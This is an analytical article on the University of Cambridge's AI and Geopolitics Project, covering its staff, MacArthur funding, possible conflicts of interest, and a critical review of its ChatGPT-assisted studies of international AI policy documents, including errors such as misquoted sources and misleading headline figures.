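# The AI and Geopolitics Project at Cambridge: Aims, Research and Arguments

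## What the project is, who runs it and who pays for it

The AI and Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO) is a research and advocacy project on artificial intelligence and international relations at the University of Cambridge. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, directs it from the Bennett School of Public Policy. The project disputes the common description of AI development as a race between the United States and China, and looks for areas where governments could cooperate. Its main publications are a study of 714 policy documents from four international organisations, a study of 327 documents on Asian, African and G20 policy, and a 2026 anthology of essays.

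The arms race framing describes AI development as a contest between the US and China that one of them must win. People who use it often treat the contest as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. In many rivalries, though, both sides can gain, as when they trade, or both can lose, as when two states keep buying weapons in response to each other and end up poorer and no safer. AI probably involves more than one kind of contest. A lead in military targeting may come at a rival's expense, while a better way to diagnose disease need not harm any country.

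A middle power is a state with significant influence that is not a superpower, such as the UK or Japan. Alayande and Turobov (2024) also counted the United Arab Emirates, Brazil, Singapore and India in a post for the project, *Technological progress and the new industrial policy*. These states have a stake in the argument because a two-country race leaves them little to do except pick a side.

### Origins and aims

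Harding wrote about the subject before the project existed. Harding's *Lessons from history* (2020), a post on the website of Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy, discussed the United Nations Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which declared space exploration "the province of all mankind". According to Jesus College, Cambridge's *Verity Harding*, Harding was an affiliated researcher at the institute while on secondment from DeepMind, and studied how earlier generations had governed new technologies.

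The project was set up in 2023 with money from the MacArthur Foundation, a private American grant-maker. By 1 November 2023 Harding was giving interviews as its director, including ai@cam's *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?* (2023). The project began publishing regularly later. In April 2024 Turobov had just joined it full time and still called it new in *How geopolitical tensions are shaping the future of AI* (2024).

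Cambridge founded AIxGEO's host, the Bennett Institute for Public Policy, in 2018 with a donation from Peter Bennett, an alumnus. In August 2025 it expanded the Institute into the Bennett School of Public Policy, a full department with its own degrees, as the School announced in *Bennett Institute for Public Policy expands to become the Bennett School* (2025). Older documents therefore place AIxGEO at the Institute and newer ones at the School.

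In the 2023 interview, Harding objected to a "creeping acceptance" that AI was a national security battle for someone to win. The project would start from the premise that human rights should be encoded in AI, and Harding expected that AI built this way would help countries cooperate. Harding again cited the Outer Space Treaty as the example. In Harding's account, a misleading story about American and Soviet missile strength set off the space race, but political leaders, including Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy, helped steer it towards an agreement that kept nuclear weapons out of orbit.

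That precedent supports a narrower lesson than the one Harding drew. The two superpowers signed the treaty while they were still racing each other to the Moon, so it shows that rivals can agree on a limit while competing. Nuclear weapons in orbit were also one identifiable thing that two governments could give up, whereas private companies develop much of the most advanced AI and sell it for a huge range of purposes. Harding allowed for some of this. She thought a UN treaty on AI unlikely and suggested cooperation on particular matters, such as climate science or a refusal of lethal autonomous weapons. She also wanted governments to make better use of existing institutions, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries whose work produced the AI standard that the G20 adopted in 2019.

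Turobov's post of April 2024 traced the race narrative to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and to Xi Jinping's announcement that China would be an AI superpower by 2030, which some observers took as an indirect response. The rivalry then spread to semiconductors and cloud computing, and the release of ChatGPT intensified it. Turobov cited estimates from 2021 that the US contributed 39% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, its allies about 53% and China 6%. He saw this concentration as the source of a costly loop, in which disruption to supply pushes governments to bring production home, and their efforts further disrupt the international trade in chips. The figures also help to explain why the race framing appeals to Washington, since the US and its allies contribute over nine-tenths of the supply chain's value and can hope to keep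 China out of it.

The emphasis of the project's stated aims has shifted since then. An undated early statement, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI & Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO)*, gave three precedents for successful cooperation: the early Internet, international space law and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It also offered help to anyone hoping to avoid an "AI Cold War". Turobov's post put human rights and democratic principles at the heart of AI policy. A very similar sentence in the early statement refers to "sharing principles" instead of human rights and democratic principles.

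The 2026 statement, on the Bennett School of Public Policy's current *AI & Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO)* page, is much shorter and leaves out the precedents and any mention of democracy or human rights. The project's stated purpose is now to question the framing of AI as a zero-sum arms race between two superpowers and to move policy debate towards cooperation. But *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the School's June 2026 announcement of the anthology, still described the project as "dedicated to a rights-based approach".

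Both statements divide the work into the same three parts, which the School now calls pillars. The research pillar covers the origins of the narratives about AI and geopolitics and the opportunities for international collaboration. Convening means building networks of people who want a broader approach to the subject. Communication means turning the results into advice for policymakers and others, and sharing the results with the press.

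This arrangement ties the research to a campaign. In its 2026 statement, the project asks whether the arms race is the right framing, and in the next paragraph it commits itself to changing the debate. When the University of Cambridge advertised a *Research Assistant/Associate (Fixed Term)* post (2025), it asked for evidence-based alternatives to "competition-focused approaches". The new researcher would study how collaborative arrangements overcome the limits of older international bodies, and how AI-powered cyberthreats reshape alliances. A second line of work would examine the economics of AI "through a non-zero-sum lens", including how dependence on other countries' computing infrastructure, data and talent could bring mutual gain. A researcher who starts with that lens is more likely to find shared interests than to find none. Because the project does not present itself as neutral, its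 findings have to be judged by their documents and methods, which outsiders can examine.

### Staff

Harding came to the project from government and the technology industry. She was a special adviser to Nick Clegg, the UK's deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015, and worked on national security. She then became Google's head of security policy in Europe, where she worked on issues including online extremism and encryption. In all she spent a decade at Alphabet, Google's parent company, later becoming DeepMind's first global head of public policy. According to ai@cam, in that job she co-founded DeepMind's research and ethics unit and the Partnership on AI, an independent organisation with members from several sectors. In 2018 and 2019 she also sat on the OECD expert network that developed the principles she later praised in the interview, so her preference for existing institutions partly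 reflects her own experience of one. Princeton University Press published her book *AI Needs You* in March 2024.

Aleksei Turobov, a political scientist, leads the research. He joined as a research associate and is now an assistant professor at the Bennett School of Public Policy. Before Cambridge, he researched how the idea of digital sovereignty, meaning national control over digital technology, shaped British politics. His School profile, *Dr Aleksei Turobov*, describes his method as AI-driven thematic analysis, which labels passages of text and groups the labels into themes, combined with network analysis, which maps the links between organisations. In his April 2024 post, he outlined the first plan for the research, which was to study hundreds of policy documents from the UN, the OECD, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the European Union, and then look for coalitions that shared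 a view of AI.

Diane Coyle, an economist and the Bennett Professor of Public Policy, is the School's research director. She works with the project's researchers and wrote for the anthology. Alex Krook leads policy and engagement. Krook previously worked in the public policy programme of the UK's national institute for data science and AI and helped organise a Children's AI Summit there.

### Funding and outside interests

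The MacArthur Foundation has made two grants for the project through Cambridge in America, a New York body that raises support for the university in the United States. According to the foundation's *Cambridge In America* grant record, the first was $500,000 over three years and two months from 2023, to establish what the foundation then called the Geopolitics & AI Project, with a "rights-based approach". In 2026 the foundation added $600,000 over two years, which raised the annual rate from about $158,000 to $300,000. Its $1 million grant to Cambridge in America in 2025 was for an unrelated project on tools for summarising research evidence.

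The foundation shares the project's view of the arms race. Eric Sears, who directs its Technology in the Public Interest programme, called the arms race narrative "dangerous" in *Prioritizing Safety and Rights in AI Technology* and named Cambridge among the institutions it was paying to develop new approaches to AI governance and foreign policy. The foundation's president, John Palfrey, wrote an essay for the project's anthology. In *Countering the AI Arms Race*, he argues that foundations achieve more through partners than alone and that their model should be a blueprint for the great powers. The comparison is weak because a foundation risks very little by sharing its plans with another foundation, while a government that holds back has to worry about what its rival will do.

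Funders in policy research often agree with the groups they fund, and this does not make the findings wrong. But because the foundation agrees with the project, its support is poor evidence that the project has persuaded anyone who began with doubts.

Harding also has commercial interests in the field. She founded the consultancy Formation Advisory, through which she advises "the world's leading CEOs and public figures" on AI strategy, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Verity Harding* profile. Krook joined the firm in 2025 and is a senior associate there. Formation Advisory publishes testimonials from people in policy roles at OpenAI and Meta, among others. A strategic adviser to Clegg, Meta's former president of global affairs, credits the firm with helping Meta's policy leadership develop "impactful messaging".

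Two of the people who run this AI policy project therefore also work for a firm that has advised AI companies on policy, which is a potential conflict of interest. The testimonials concern the consultancy's advice, though, and give no sign that clients have a say in the Cambridge research. It is also unclear how clients would want to influence the research. Sears argues that leading American AI companies often embrace the arms race narrative because they and their investors stand to profit from it. If he is right, the project is criticising a narrative that benefits some of the consultancy's potential clients. But companies that sell AI around the world also have reasons to want open markets and compatible rules, and on those points their interests are closer to the project's.

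### Events and commentary in 2024

The project's first public work dealt with elections. On 21 May 2024, in a year when 68 countries were going to the polls, the Bennett Institute held a discussion of AI, elections and the media, hosted by Coyle. The School's account, *Navigating the intersection of AI regulation, electoral Integrity, and media accountability* (2024), records considerable disagreement about how much there was to fear. Gina Neff, who directed Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, wanted British parties to agree on responsible use of generative AI before the general election. Ella McPherson, a sociologist of digital media, pointed to extensive research suggesting that propaganda has limited effects, and asked who gained from the anxiety about deepfakes. She added that uncertainty about the effects was itself slowly eroding support for democracy. Henry Ajder,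 an expert on deepfakes, warned that detection tools were not yet foolproof.

Turobov (2024) took up McPherson's question in a companion post, *AI and geopolitics in elections*. He argued that when an election goes wrong, governments prefer to blame foreign powers using AI than to admit to weak institutions, poor media or lost public trust. He accepted that hostile actors can misuse AI, and he listed helpful uses, such as finding duplicate entries on electoral rolls. His argument about blame is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because he does not examine any election in which a government used foreign AI as an excuse.

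His next subject was the computer outage of 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled more than 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted banks, hospitals and airlines. Some commentators concluded that countries should depend less on foreign suppliers. Turobov (2024) drew the opposite lesson in *Beyond sovereignty*, arguing that the recovery was fast because companies pooled their efforts, with Microsoft even opening communication with its cloud competitors Amazon and Google. But all four companies are American, and their cooperation is weak evidence that rival states would cooperate. The outage also spread so far because so many organisations relied on one supplier, which is what advocates of digital sovereignty worry about. Turobov acknowledged the danger of relying on a single overseas vendor but still judged autonomy riskier.

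The September 2024 post on industrial policy comes closest to the project's central subject. Alayande and Turobov argue that governments hesitate to work through bodies such as the UN and the OECD because they fear falling behind in what they see as a zero-sum game. Instead, governments subsidise their own chip industries, restrict exports and make agreements with one or two partners at a time. Alayande and Turobov do not deny that the rivalry is real, but they recommend reforming the international bodies and replacing broad trade restrictions with targeted export controls and investment screening. They also say small agreements allow quicker responses to specific problems, and cite Singapore, which deals with both the US and China on AI and so does not fit easily into a contest between two camps.

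## How the project reads policy documents, and what it found in four international organisations

The project's evidence for cooperation comes mainly from policy documents, which its researchers sort with the help of ChatGPT. In May 2024, Turobov, Coyle and Harding described the method in *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* and tried it on United Nations documents. In December, they extended it to documents from the OECD, NATO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the project's first main report, *Moving beyond competition*. They proposed domain-specific cooperation, in which countries work together on AI in one field at a time, such as health or agriculture, instead of seeking a general treaty.

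### Coding documents with ChatGPT

Thematic analysis begins with codes, the short labels that a researcher gives to passages of text. A code covers a single topic, while a theme expresses something that several codes have in common. The work is slow, and two people can code the same text differently. The Cambridge team built a customised version of ChatGPT to do the first round. They supplied it with three texts on thematic analysis, instructed it to act as an academic expert in the method, and broke the task into steps:

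1. ChatGPT codes the significant passages of a document and supplies a direct quotation for each code.
2. It groups similar codes into clusters and describes what the codes in each cluster share.
3. It searches the document again for passages about AI and gives these their own codes, because many policy documents deal with AI only in part.

The researchers then check the results, develop the themes and interpret them.

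In one of the UN documents, *The Secretary-General's video message to the Artificial Intelligence for Global Good Summit*, Guterres (2017) told delegates that the UN "stands ready to be a universal platform for discussion". ChatGPT copied the sentence correctly and coded it "UN's Role in AI Governance". The code is reasonable but goes further than the sentence, because Guterres offered a place to talk about AI and did not propose that the UN govern it.

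### How accurate the coding was

The pilot covered 63 UN documents and press releases from 2017 to March 2024. ChatGPT produced more than 700 codes, or about 11 per document. One conclusion the researchers drew from these codes was that the UN's discussion of security had moved from international law towards national sovereignty. The sample averages only about nine documents a year, so a handful of texts could produce such a shift.

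Turobov and colleagues found an error roughly once every 15 to 20 documents, which implies three or four in the whole pilot. Sometimes ChatGPT made up a quotation from its own summary of the document. Other times it chose the wrong code. For example, it applied "AI Governance" to a passage on designing autonomous systems so that humans remain accountable, and the researchers thought "AI Design" fitted better. Either code seems defensible, so the error rate depends partly on the checker's judgement.

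At the same rate, ChatGPT would have made about 36 to 48 errors in the 714 documents of the December report before anyone reviewed its work. This estimate is based only on UN texts, and NATO press conferences and OECD economic reports may be easier or harder to code.

The true rate may also have been higher. The working paper prints 17 sample quotations, and a comparison of seven of them with the UN's originals turns up three faults:

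- One quotation has the UK predicting that AI "could revolutionize peacekeeping operations". The sentence is not in the British document. Woodward (2023), in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, made the milder point that AI could support peace operations, with potential benefits for situational awareness.
- Another describes a UN committee discussing how AI could save energy and reduce emissions. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 21st meeting* (2023) contains no such discussion. Delegates talked about clean energy and then, separately, about AI in connection with modern slavery and privacy.
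- A third attributes a study of AI and human rights to the Secretary-General. The study was the work of an independent expert, as Kaye (2018), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, makes clear.

The seven quotations come from six documents and are not a random sample. Still, if ChatGPT made only three or four errors in 63 documents, finding three in these six would be quite a coincidence. The manual check that the researchers recommend also missed these faults, and the first two quotations appear again in the December report. That report also introduces a fault into a quotation that the working paper had reproduced correctly. Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, wrote that suppliers of AI should respect other countries' sovereignty and laws. The December version adds a clause about "the importance of ethical considerations" that is not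 in the letter.

Turobov and his co-authors compared ChatGPT's codes with the results of topic modelling, an older statistical technique. Topic modelling treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. The researchers applied it only to the UN texts from 2019 and 2021 and found six topics in each year. One 2019 topic, for instance, combined words such as "military", "weapon" and "human", and they labelled it security and military applications.

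The topics broadly resemble the subjects of the codes, which suggests that ChatGPT did not miss the main subjects in those two years. But topic modelling cannot detect a false quotation, and the researchers acknowledged that its topics are not equivalent to codes. Comparing ChatGPT's coding with that of people who had coded some of the same documents without seeing its results would have been more informative.

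In late April 2024, while the team was working on the NATO documents, ChatGPT stopped returning direct quotations. The researchers tried more than ten versions of their custom model and got only paraphrases. They blamed new OpenAI restrictions on reproducing text, relying partly on ChatGPT's answer when asked why. A chatbot is a poor source on its maker's policies, so the cause is uncertain. The change added manual work, since someone now had to compare each paraphrase with the original text. The team reported that the coding remained accurate, but the pilot's error rate comes from documents that ChatGPT could still quote.

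### The study of 714 documents

For *Moving beyond competition*, the researchers collected documents dated from 2016 to March 2024. The 63 UN documents were the ones from the pilot. The United States belongs to all four organisations, and China belongs to two.

| Organisation | Documents | Share of total | Is China a member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 363 | 51% | No |
| NATO | 145 | 20% | No |
| WTO | 143 | 20% | Yes |
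| UN | 63 | 9% | Yes |

Turobov and colleagues divided the period into three phases. Until 2018 the organisations were mostly optimistic about AI and considered it in terms of their usual work, such as trade for the WTO and defence for NATO. From 2019 to 2021 they paid more attention to ethics and risk, and after that they developed more detailed rules and principles.

The team then used network analysis to draw maps that connect the four organisations to the themes in their documents. The size of each point represents its betweenness centrality, a measure of how often it lies on the shortest path between other points. A theme that connects many otherwise separate points therefore looks large. But with only four organisations on the map, almost any theme that three or four of them discuss will look large. The links also don't show an organisation's position on a theme.

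The maps show three clusters. The first contains principles and risk management, including NATO's rules for responsible military AI, the OECD's work on trustworthy AI and the UN's emphasis on human rights. The second covers practical policy in areas such as cybersecurity and the digital economy. The third covers applications, such as AI in health and agriculture.

Turobov and his co-authors interpreted this pattern as strategic complementarity, meaning that organisations with different mandates complement each other's work on AI without formal coordination. For example, the UN might set development goals while the OECD advises on policy and the WTO deals with trade in the necessary technology. The researchers saw an advantage in several centres of expertise, because no government would have to hand over authority to a single new body. They selected agriculture, education, cybersecurity, the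 environment and health from the shared themes as fields for cooperation.

### Health and the other four fields

On health, the UN mainly sets a goal. In *Secretary-General's message for Third Artificial Intelligence for Good Summit*, Guterres (2019) spoke of AI's promise of "improved access to health care".

The OECD contributes analysis, in which it argues that AI could make care more effective and fairer. It also warns that medical systems need large amounts of training data and may fail on patients whose data differ even slightly from it. This is a good reason to cooperate, since a system trained on data from several countries has a better chance of working for all of them. The OECD also concluded in 2021 that many health applications "would gain considerably from cross-border collaboration".

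Turobov and colleagues include that sentence in an appendix but not in their discussion of health. Elsewhere they cut the words that limit the same OECD publication's call to health data, and quote it as a general call to harmonise approaches to AI. The full sentence would have supported their argument better, because it describes cooperation in a single field.

The WTO's contribution is two examples from its members. Canada told the WTO about a project to improve Uganda's data systems for managing COVID-19, and the United Arab Emirates, in an account of its own trade policy, described an app that monitors patients for life-threatening conditions. The Ugandan project is a case of cooperation across borders, although Canada and Uganda are not rivals in AI. Neither example shows that the WTO itself has a policy on medical AI. NATO has no part in this field, or in education and agriculture.

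The evidence for the other fields is similarly uneven. In agriculture, the best example is a phone app for cotton farmers that identifies soil types, diagnoses plant diseases and gives local market prices. Members of the WTO's cotton committee also heard that farmers would need smartphones, electricity and reliable internet access to use such tools. Turobov and his co-authors write that the WTO showed AI and blockchain improving farming, but the remark they quote is from an EU delegate, who said only that the EU would like to understand these technologies better. They use the same remark as evidence of environmental benefits.

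AI may well help with environmental problems, but the quotations in this field also do little to show that the four organisations are already working towards the same goal. The UN quotation, about energy and emissions, is the one missing from the meeting record. The WTO quotation is the Emirates' description of its national recycling and resource policy. NATO's is its Secretary General's remark that climate change is a "crisis multiplier", which doesn't mention AI. That leaves the OECD, whose evidence includes a trucking company that used sensors and better routes to improve its fuel efficiency by 15%.

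For cybersecurity, the authors quote the OECD on the benefits of sharing "experience, resources, code and potentially even data" between countries. The quotation comes from a paper about software for competition investigations, which has little to do with cyberattacks. The material on education is more relevant. Both the OECD and the UN's education experts expected AI to help teachers adapt lessons to individual pupils but worried that it would widen inequalities.

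### Shared subjects and agreement

Organisations that share a theme are discussing the same subject, but they may not agree about it. Two governments can produce long documents on AI and security because each fears the other. At the October 2023 UN meeting, for example, Russia's delegate used a debate on AI and privacy to accuse the West of obstructing technology transfer to preserve its "global domination". China's delegate accused the United States of large-scale "cybertheft", and the American delegate complained about governments that spy on journalists. A thematic analysis could reasonably code all three speeches as being about privacy.

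Zhang's letter also mixes common ground and conflict. The Chinese initiative it presents calls for international cooperation on AI and supports discussions within the UN on an institution to govern it. The initiative also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, presumably meaning American export controls. China was offering to cooperate, but partly on the condition that the United States give up one of its main tools in the rivalry.

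The choice of organisations makes agreement easier to find. China does not belong to the OECD or NATO, which together supplied 71% of the documents, and most NATO countries also belong to the OECD. If NATO's principles for AI resemble the OECD's, this is partly because many of the same governments approved both. Such a resemblance is weak evidence that either organisation could reach an agreement with China.

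The project has been fairly open about this limit. The Bennett School's *Global opportunities for AI policy in 2025* (2024), which announced the report, called the organisations "western-anchored" and promised a second study with a broader scope. The Bennett School (2025) described them as "Western-run". This is a strange description of the UN, because China has a veto in the Security Council.

NATO's documents are especially hard to read as support for cooperation with China. In 2019 Jens Stoltenberg, then secretary general, said that NATO's security depended on its technological edge, and cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2021 his deputy, Mircea Geoană, said that "we are in the midst of the most intense technological race" in recent history. Turobov and colleagues quote both men, but argue that NATO's commitment to lawful and accountable AI still complements the work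 of the UN and the OECD. Perhaps it does, but an alliance can follow strict rules on military AI and still try to stay ahead of a rival.

A little evidence supports the other side. In 2018 Rose Gottemoeller, then NATO's deputy secretary general, spoke at a security forum in Beijing and called it an especially suitable place to discuss AI. But the report's summary of the WTO documents records growing restrictions on AI exports and foreign investment in the following years.

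Comparing governments directly shows the rivalry more clearly. In The Asset's *Global cooperation on AI governance under way*, researchers described using topic modelling on countries' approaches to AI. EU countries clustered together, as did Latin American ones, but China and the United States did not cluster with any other state. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) was more hopeful. It compared more than 40 documents from American and Chinese governments and companies, identified areas of overlap in how they handled AI risks, and recommended these as topics for dialogue. This conclusion is more cautious than the Cambridge team's finding of "natural alignment", even though the smaller study looked at the two rivals themselves.

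### Starting with narrow fields

Turobov, Coyle and Harding argue that cooperation can start in narrow fields while the rivalry continues. Countries would choose areas where the security risks are low and the benefits are clear, and keep sensitive work to themselves. Early successes would then build trust and make harder subjects easier to approach. In the Bennett School's words, governments can achieve more by "narrowing the surface area of agreement" than by seeking a grand bargain. The authors also think countries with technical skill and good diplomatic connections could act as "honest brokers", a role that would suit many middle powers.

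This claim is more modest and more convincing than the claim of natural alignment. The United States and China need not agree about chips or weapons to benefit from better tools for diagnosing disease. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese academics still cooperate significantly on AI, and that some companies do too, but that cooperation between the two governments has been much more limited. This matters for the Cambridge proposal because joint health programmes or shared rules on data would need government approval.

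The five fields also differ in how much rivals would risk by cooperating. Sharing a crop disease app carries very little risk for a government. Medical data are more sensitive, because governments may not want a rival to hold their citizens' health records. Cybersecurity is hardly a low-risk field. NATO's main contribution to it is the decision that a cyberattack can trigger Article 5, the alliance's commitment to collective defence. The attacker might well be one of the rivals the project hopes to bring together.

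Turobov and colleagues reasonably reply that rival governments might cooperate on cybersecurity against criminals and terrorists, as they sometimes do on counter-terrorism, even while they spy on each other. Such groups can use powerful AI models without large computing facilities, because these models can now run on personal devices.

The idea that trust will spread from easy fields to difficult ones is the least supported part of the argument. The paper includes no example of rivals who began with AI in health or farming and went on to agree about something more sensitive. A dispute over chips or espionage could also end the cooperation on health. And if governments cooperate because they give up nothing by doing so, they may not learn much about whether they can trust each other when the stakes are higher.

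Broader talks have continued, with the United Nations holding the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. But a forum for discussion is much less than a treaty, so the project could still be right that a general agreement is too difficult for now.

### Use of the report

There is little public sign that governments have used *Moving beyond competition*. Turobov cited it in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* as the predecessor of his later research, and the project's second report builds on it. Outside the project, *Big Meaning* (2025), a paper on using AI to analyse large collections of text, discusses the Cambridge team's work alongside other attempts to use language models for thematic analysis.

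## What the project found in Asian, African and G20 policy

In December 2025 the project published its second main report, *Pragmatic pluralism*, on forums outside the mostly Western group it had studied first. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) used much the same method to analyse 327 documents from 2015 to 2024. They use "pragmatic pluralism" to mean AI governance in which regions use different rules to reach shared goals. They argue that most of the world already governs AI this way and does not need to choose between an American and a Chinese camp.

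| Forum | Documents | Members in 2024 | Are the US and China members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) | 72 | 21 economies | Yes, both |
| Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | 85 | 10 states | No |
| African Union | 99 | 55 states | No |
| G20 | 71 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Yes, both |

In 2024 ASEAN's secretary-general complained that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were missing from the major initiatives on AI governance. The study covers many of these countries, which belong to the African Union or ASEAN.

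Its headline figure is misleading, though. Turobov and colleagues write that a "global majority" representing 62% of world GDP is rejecting the choice between the two superpowers, and the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) repeats the number. But 62% is the share of APEC alone, as the School's earlier post on that forum, *Beyond western paradigms* (2025), makes clear. APEC includes the United States and China, which produce more than half of its output, so the figure counts both superpowers among those rejecting a choice between them. Turobov's one-page policy brief, *Pragmatic Pluralism*, makes the same argument without the figure.

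Turobov and colleagues make a smaller mistake in their case for including the G20. They count seven non-Western or Global South presidencies in the nine years from 2016 to 2024, but one of the seven is South Africa's, which was in 2025.

### Ten shared themes

The researchers linked a theme to a forum if the theme appeared at least eight times in that forum's documents. Ten themes met this threshold in all four forums: digital transformation, the digital economy, transformative AI, gender equality, policy development, education and skills, international cooperation, work, climate and environmental policy, and AI strategy.

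APEC's documents mentioned gender equality 21 times, ASEAN's 13, the African Union's 30 and the G20's 27. The forums approached it differently. An APEC article argued that governance is "fundamentally flawed" if women are not at the centre of it. In a joint statement with the United States, ASEAN promised to prepare women and other groups to use AI. The African Union pledged to close the gender gap in developing and adopting AI, and G20 ministers encouraged more girls to study digital subjects.

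These promises address related problems but are not interchangeable. APEC's documents mention an Amazon recruiting tool that did not rate candidates in a gender-neutral way. Enrolling more girls in computing courses might eventually make such tools less likely, but it would not help a woman whose application one had already rejected.

Eight mentions in nine or ten years is also a low threshold. If the researchers had required fourteen, four of the ten themes would have dropped out, including gender equality and international cooperation. Some of the others, such as digital transformation, are so broad that almost any collection of AI policy documents would mention them.

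### Different rules for the same job

The report's central idea is functional equivalence, the claim that different rules can do the same job, so that partners need not adopt identical laws. The main example is bias in AI systems:

- APEC recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new systems before wider use.
- ASEAN asks organisations that deploy AI to have safeguards against decisions that worsen discrimination.
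- The African Union wants to reduce social inequalities that AI might amplify, and calls for data that reflect Africa's cultural diversity.
- G20 culture ministers called for training data from a wide range of languages and cultures.

Turobov and colleagues conclude that "the safety outcome is the same". Their documents cannot show this, because the four passages describe what someone should do without reporting the results. A test might compare how often credit-scoring systems wrongly reject women or minority applicants under each approach. The measures also work at different stages. Better data can prevent some bias and a sandbox can reveal what remains, so a regulator might want both.

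In the ASEAN example, Turobov also described voluntary guidance as mandatory. He told the Bennett School's news service that Southeast Asian nations "mandate algorithmic safeguards", and later called ASEAN's rule on telling people about AI decisions mandatory. Both measures come from the 2024 ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which states that deployers "should" have safeguards. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, adoption is entirely voluntary and the guide replaces no member state's law. The law firm Linklaters also read the guide as not legally binding in *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance and ethics*. Turobov's own policy brief correctly refers to "voluntary standards".

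A voluntary guide could still be as effective as a law if companies followed it. In *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, the US-ASEAN Business Council judged that the guide's effect would depend on how closely governments referred to it in their national strategies. Turobov and colleagues don't examine whether governments did so.

The comparison is even weaker on transparency. APEC wants policymakers to deliberate before they use AI in decisions, ASEAN wants organisations to tell people when they use it, and the G20 endorses general principles. For the African Union, the researchers quote a call for AI that fits "the culture and aspirations of the African people", but a system can fit a culture without explaining its decisions, such as why it refused someone a loan.

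### The split over data

The forums disagree most clearly about who should control data. In 2022 the African Union described data sovereignty as the view that a state should protect and control data generated in or passing through its national internet infrastructure. The fear is that foreign companies will collect African data, train AI on it and sell the results back to Africans. G20 trade ministers declared in 2019 that moving data across borders raises productivity and innovation. The researchers group APEC with the G20 and ASEAN with the African Union.

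The paper offers a plausible economic explanation. Countries with large technology companies gain from access to the world's data, while countries without them see the profits go elsewhere. According to the paper, the two policies cannot be merged into a single framework but are functionally equivalent, because each solves the problem its own members face.

This changes the meaning of "equivalent", which in the discussion of bias described rules that produced the same result. Here two rules are equivalent if each suits the government that chose it, and by that standard American export controls and Chinese chip subsidies would be equivalent too. A company that wants to move medical records out of a country needs to know whether it may, and one of the policies being compared can allow the transfer while the other forbids it.

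The split is also less tidy than the report suggests. The evidence on ASEAN is mainly a complaint in a magazine article about "data poverty" in the Global South and a ministerial statement in favour of language models for local languages. Neither is a call for governments to stop data from leaving. Indonesia belongs to ASEAN, APEC and the G20, which puts it on both sides. G20 leaders have qualified their support for the free flow of data since at least 2017, when they tied it to respect for privacy and data protection law, according to the G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025).

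Turobov and colleagues propose that countries use "data bridges" to share data for particular purposes, such as climate research or pandemic response, while keeping control of the rest. This is one of the report's better ideas, and it works whether or not the two policies are equivalent.

### Influence through hosting

Convening power is influence gained by hosting talks where rivals meet and rules are developed. The main example is ASEAN, which dealt with three large powers in 2024. It agreed with the United States to work on compatible approaches to AI governance. At a summit with China it "noted" Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative, meaning it acknowledged the proposal without endorsing it. With India it issued a statement on skills, infrastructure and risk management.

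In *ASEAN's AI 'Third Way' is a masterclass in geopolitical strategy* (2025), Turobov found no language about an arms race or technological supremacy in ASEAN's 85 documents. An LSE commentary from outside the project, *Southeast Asia artificial intelligence governance guide in formation* (2024), also concluded that ASEAN did not seem to be picking sides.

Avoiding a choice between great powers is a real achievement for smaller states, but it is not the same as having power over them. Turobov and colleagues claim that ASEAN forces the great powers to engage on its terms, yet they give no case in which the United States, China or India changed a policy as a result. The three texts also come from separate meetings, so they don't show ASEAN bringing rivals together. Tech Policy Press' *Africa is writing AI rules faster than the world notices* argues that regulatory influence tends to follow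 market size and control of infrastructure. ASEAN's large market may therefore explain whatever leverage it has better than its skill as a host does.

APEC is a better example of rivals meeting. In 2023 the American president said he had discussed AI with Xi Jinping on the sidelines of its leaders' retreat. But the United States was hosting APEC that year. In 2026 China hosted APEC's leaders in Shenzhen, with the American-hosted G20 summit due a few weeks later, as Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*. When the superpowers host the meetings themselves, smaller members gain less from the forum's role as neutral ground.

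The African Union's influence is harder to establish. Turobov and colleagues credit it with "aspirational autonomy", meaning it sets goals beyond its present means and uses them to attract partners. Turobov (2025), in *Strategic paradox*, was more cautious, noting that about 590 million Africans lack electricity and that most of the union's 99 documents are broad digital policies or communiqués. Okolo (2026), in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future*, writes that foreign aid and American and Chinese competition for influence increasingly shape Africa's AI sector. Ambitious plans don't remove this dependence on outsiders, though they may well help African governments bargain with them.

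### COVID-19 and shared problems

Turobov and colleagues also claim that COVID-19 compressed about a decade of rule-making into two or three years. They say governments discussed AI in general terms before the pandemic, deployed it quickly to manage the crisis, and began turning the lessons into permanent rules in 2023. Some of the documents fit this account. In 2020, ASEAN health ministers called for more use of AI to exchange information, and the African Union described the pandemic as the biggest catalyst for large-scale digital transformation in Africa.

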